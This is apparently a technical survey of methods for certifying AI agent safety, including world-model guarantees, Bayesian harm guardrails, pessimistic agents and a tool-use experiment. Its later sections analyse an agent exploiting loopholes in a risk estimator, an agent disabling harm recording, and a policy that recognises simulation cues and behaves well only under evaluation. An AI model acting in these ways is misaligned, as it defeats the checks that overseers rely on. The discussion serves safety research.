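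Defining the domain by the agent's goals instead of its surroundings doesn't solve the problem. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to reach given states in a given order in a finite world. It proves that for any fixed, suboptimal policy whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal, and any failure rate below 100%, there is a sufficiently long goal on which the policy exceeds that rate, measured relative to the best possible policy. For example, if an agent completes each of many independent subtasks 99% as often as the best agent, it completes 69 in a row only about half as often.

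They propose certifying single transitions instead. Their procedure offers the agent pairs of goals about how often a transition will occur in $n$ attempts, and infers from its choices what probability the agent implicitly assigns to the transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most $\delta$, the inferred probability differs from the true probability $P$ by at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

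With nine attempts, a failure rate of 10% and a true probability of one half, the error can be up to 0.094. However, the published algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can check whether an agent understands a transition the certifier already knows, but it can't bound the error for transitions the certifier doesn't know.

### The case for guarantees from world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that dangerous AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that violations never happen or an upper bound on their probability.

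The world model has to cover the worst case. It must include all relevant future effects of the system and, where feasible, over-approximate them by allowing more behaviour than the real world can produce. A system that is safe under everything the model allows is then safe in reality. Pessimistic dynamics models apply the same principle by minimising return over a set that contains the true dynamics.

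The work is a position paper and doesn't prove a guarantee for any particular AI system, but it gives a simple example of how model error would weaken one. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. The policy then meets the specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The same calculation gives the smallest valid deduction in the simulation lemma. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%. To guarantee 99% over the same number of steps, $\epsilon$ must be about 0.00001.

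Dalrymple and colleagues argue for accepting this burden mainly because tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone can also build triggers into a model that are cryptographically hard to find. Test results also apply only if the inputs after deployment resemble those in the test, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that deployment itself can change the inputs. For instance, human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

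One argument for certifying AI systems before deployment draws on the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports certificates for systems with well-understood physics, such as a heating controller. It is weaker for an internet agent, because there is no comparable theory of what people will write or do.

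They want developers above some level of risk to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Failing to find a fault would not be enough. Society could then set numerical limits, such as how many accidents of a given size are allowed per year. A certified lower bound could supply one of the figures in a safety case, but the developer would still have to argue that the six conditions hold.

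The value of such a bound depends on the world model used to compute it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on a scale from 0 to 5. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a model formally verified against the laws of physics is at level 4. At level 5, no model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. On this scale, most neural-network models in offline reinforcement learning are at level 1, even if they are pessimistic.

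### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the risk of one proposed action at a time. A guardrail checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks it if the bound on the probability of harm exceeds a limit. An upper bound on the probability of harm also gives a lower bound on expected reward if the reward is 1 when no harm occurs and 0 otherwise.

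The guardrail starts with a list of theories about the world and a prior probability for each. As data arrive, it updates these to posterior probabilities. Let $p(\tau)$ be the posterior of theory $\tau$ and $h(\tau)$ the probability of harm that the theory predicts for the action. The guardrail finds the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product $p(\tau)\,h(\tau)$ and uses $h(\tilde\tau)$ as its bound. If the true theory $\tau^*$ has the highest posterior, then

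$$p(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*)\ \le\ p(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \le\ p(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau),$$

so $h(\tau^*)\le h(\tilde\tau)$, and the bound is valid.

If the observations are independent draws from the same source, the true theory has the highest posterior from some point on, with probability 1. The evaluator can't tell from this result when that point comes, and until then the bound can be badly wrong. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 1% and predicts harm with probability 90%, while another has a posterior of 90% and predicts harm with probability 2%. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its probability of harm gives 0.009 for the true theory and 0.018 for the other. The guardrail uses the theory with the larger product, so it reports a risk of 2% when the true risk is 90%.

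A stronger result covers data that depend on earlier events, such as the agent's own actions. The guardrail keeps every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. Its bound is the highest probability of harm under any of these theories. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, the bound holds simultaneously for every step and action with probability at least $1-\delta$.

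The proof shows that the true theory stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. On average, the reciprocal of the theory's posterior never increases, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times the prior is at most $\delta$. As long as it doesn't fall below that threshold, the theory stays in the set.

Both results require the true theory to be on the list. The second also requires a very small $\alpha$ if the list is long. With 1,024 equally probable theories and 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail has to account for a theory that is 20,000 times less probable than the better ones combined. If the true theory's prior were $2^{-1000}$, as it might be for a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down, hardly any theory could be excluded, and the bound would often be vacuous.

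Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible payout rules. If an arm pays more than a certain amount, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with $\alpha$ close to 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, it performed much like a guardrail that simply averages the risk over all theories.

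In a separate test with large values of $\alpha$, the bound was correct more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, the bound was usually too low.

Because the limit applies to each action separately, the risk over a whole episode can be much higher.

Several problems must be solved before such a guardrail could protect a real system. The posterior is hard to compute, the search for the most cautious theory has to finish before each action, and a learned approximation introduces its own errors. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to keep the agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Finding such loopholes is a form of model exploitation in which the agent exploits errors in the risk estimate instead of the predicted return.

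### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that itself reasons about the worst case. The agent takes its world models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case return over these models. The agent may let a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action when the mentor might do much better or when every policy has a worst-case return of 0.

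The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event $E$, for example a particular kind of accident. Let $\mu_E$ be a world model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and pays no reward ever after. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of this model, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

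The model $\mu_E$ works like the HALT state in MOReL. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and the real world produce the same data, so $\mu_E$ remains in the set if $\beta$ is high enough. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case return of 0, and the agent therefore chooses another action or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe the accident in advance, provided that the agent's model class contains $\mu_E$.

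The required pessimism can be extreme. If the prior probability of $\mu_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the data rule out many wrong models and raise the probability of the right ones.

"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a pessimistic agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds its mentor's, and that the agent asks the mentor for help less and less. Both results hold only as time goes to infinity, so they don't give a lower bound on performance at a particular deployment date. The mentor may still cause an accident. The agent is also an idealisation that can be computed only for very simple classes of models.

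The theorem is therefore best understood as a proof that worst-case reasoning can prevent accidents nobody has specified. It doesn't provide a way to certify existing language models, because they don't choose their actions by worst-case reasoning.

### Objections about the open world

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. With enough uncertainty, however, the guarantee is valid but vacuous.

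They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this ability would show that accurate world models are possible. But a harmful plan needs an accurate model only of the steps it uses, while a certifier needs an accurate model of everything the system might do. Lu, Wu and colleagues similarly note that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever its task doesn't involve.

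The third reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then examine the assumptions. But some strategies demand more than others. Direct trials rely on the assumption that they represent deployment, but they don't require a model of the dynamics.

One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be anything but vacuous, and objects that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring pointless. Someone replying agrees that much of the proposal isn't ready, but thinks it could help make software more secure. Software is a more promising domain because a program's behaviour follows from its code.

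The objection to monitoring is mistaken, because a guarantee depends on assumptions that can stop being true. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this by asking for world models that people can audit or monitor while the system runs. The charge that such guarantees are vacuous is harder to answer. A worked certificate for an open-ended agent would refute it, but their paper doesn't contain one.

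Another commenter on the post asks how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology. The position paper proposes listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring safety under all of them. Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds. If customers may write anything, in the worst case one of them talks the agent into refunding everything. A fixed limit of 50 euros per customer would cap the loss whatever anyone writes. The limit makes the bound useful by restricting what can happen, without requiring a better understanding of the customers.

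Some critics interpret the proposal as a guarantee of a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies in an online discussion that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the aim is a known level of risk. This goal is more realistic, but a certifier still has to determine what that level is.

### A test with tool-using language models

Zhu and colleagues tested their acceptance rule on language models that call software tools. The agent was a fairly small model, either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B. After the agent proposed a call, a learned world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, suggested a revision and predicted its consequences. The rule then determined whether to accept the revision or keep the agent's call.

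As in their theorem, the Dual-Frontier rule accepts a revision if its predicted advantage is still positive after deductions for sampling error and model error. Here the deduction for model error is a conformal margin, which the researchers fitted on 20% of the requests. The table gives the average success rate on the other 80%, over three benchmarks of tool use:

| Rule for accepting a revision | Llama | Qwen |
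|---|---|---|
| Never (agent alone) | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| World model is confident | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| Repeated predictions agree | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Predicted risk is low ("pessimistic") | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Accepting every revision made both agents worse, so the rule for accepting revisions matters a great deal. The "pessimistic" rule applies a fixed threshold to a risk score and doesn't compute a lower bound. Most of Dual-Frontier's gain comes from the predicted advantage. With Llama, a version without the two deductions reached 84.6%, and adding them raised that by 7 points.

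The published figures for one benchmark, BFCL v4, are inconsistent. With Llama, always accepting the revision gives a success rate of 22.5%, so the revision is right for 22.5% of requests. Dual-Frontier keeps the agent's own call for 44.4% of requests. Even if all those calls were right and Dual-Frontier accepted every correct revision, its success rate could be at most 66.9%, but the paper reports 78.1%. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the researchers measured them differently from their description, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

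The rule doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem on reusable certificates, which requires a finite world and fresh samples of every state and action. Zhu and colleagues say they don't claim such a certificate for the tool-use tests. Only the conformal guarantee remains, and it requires new requests to be exchangeable with those used for calibration. A random split of a benchmark meets this requirement, but requests to a deployed agent may not, because its users and tools change.

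Even on the benchmarks, the guarantee holds only on average over all requests, so it can fail more often for the accepted revisions. It also doesn't cover real harm, because the benchmarks only compare tool calls with reference answers.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

A lower bound on return applies only to the reward that someone specified. If an agent books travel and the reward counts correct bookings, a certified success rate of 95% doesn't limit how often the agent sends a passport number to a stranger. A tighter bound or a better model wouldn't help, because the reward doesn't account for such disclosures.

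The exploding slot machine is a more extreme case, because the arms that pay the most are also the most likely to cause an explosion. A certifier who looks only at the reward per step would favour the most dangerous policy and could have a valid bound for it.

Adding harm to the reward requires a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this routine for limited properties, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. It is much harder for a rule like "never give harmful advice", because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world.

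The measurement can also fail after deployment. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the system records harm. While the recording works, both make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. If an agent disables the recording, the new data support the theory about records, even though safety depends on predicting the harm itself.

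Worst-case reasoning offers some protection. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the recording first fails. If tampering is a harm under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But someone has to include that theory in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover what happens after a successful attempt.

### Rare catastrophes behind a good average

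A certified return is an average, so a lower bound of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 still allows a catastrophe that scores 0 in up to 1% of episodes. That rate is far too high for many uses, so the certifier needs a separate bound on the probability of a catastrophe.

The same methods can bound the probability of a catastrophe if the reward is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, but the model has to be extremely accurate. Over $H$ steps with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the deduction for model error can be as large as about $H\varepsilon$. Certifying a risk of at most one in a million over 100 steps therefore requires an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-8}$ or less, even if the model predicts no catastrophes.

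Counting transitions can't reach that accuracy in practice. In the earlier system with 10 states and 20 state-action pairs, the general formula would require about $7\times10^{16}$ samples of each pair. Ruling out only one specified event for a single pair would take about 300 million records in which the event doesn't occur. Direct trials would take about three million episodes without a catastrophe.

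A low risk is easier to certify when several safeguards would all have to fail before harm occurred. Dalrymple and colleagues describe fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to calculate the risk of a whole system from the risks of its parts. If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes and a monitor misses one failure in 1,000, the risk of an undetected failure is one in a million per episode, provided the two fail independently. But a monitor trained on the same data as the policy may be wrong in exactly the same situations, and the risk could then be close to one in 1,000.

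### Policies that recognise the model

A policy may behave differently if it can detect that it is running in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this as a reason why tests alone can't rule out a system that deliberately behaves well during evaluation. This can also happen unintentionally if a policy reacts to details that differ between the model and the world.

A bound based on total variation holds for every policy, including one that is trying to detect whether it is in the model. If episodes start the same way in the model and in the world, the policy's runs in the two can be matched step by step, as in the proof of MOReL's bound. If the model's total variation error is at most 0.0001 per step and an episode lasts 100 steps, the probability of any behaviour differs between the model and the world by at most about one percentage point.

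The protection depends on measuring the model's error on everything the policy can observe. Suppose all email addresses in a simulated office end in "example.com", and a purchasing agent pays suppliers correctly only when it sees such addresses. An evaluator who compares only payments and deliveries may find the model accurate and certify a bound that is wrong in the real office. If the comparison includes the addresses, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be, because the simulated runs contain no evidence about how the agent behaves when it sees real addresses.

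Making the simulation more realistic removes only the clues that someone has noticed. Certifying an agent that reads text would require a bound on the error over all the text the agent sees, which a good average score on logged examples doesn't provide. A single unusual phrase may barely affect the average and still be enough for the agent to recognise the simulation.
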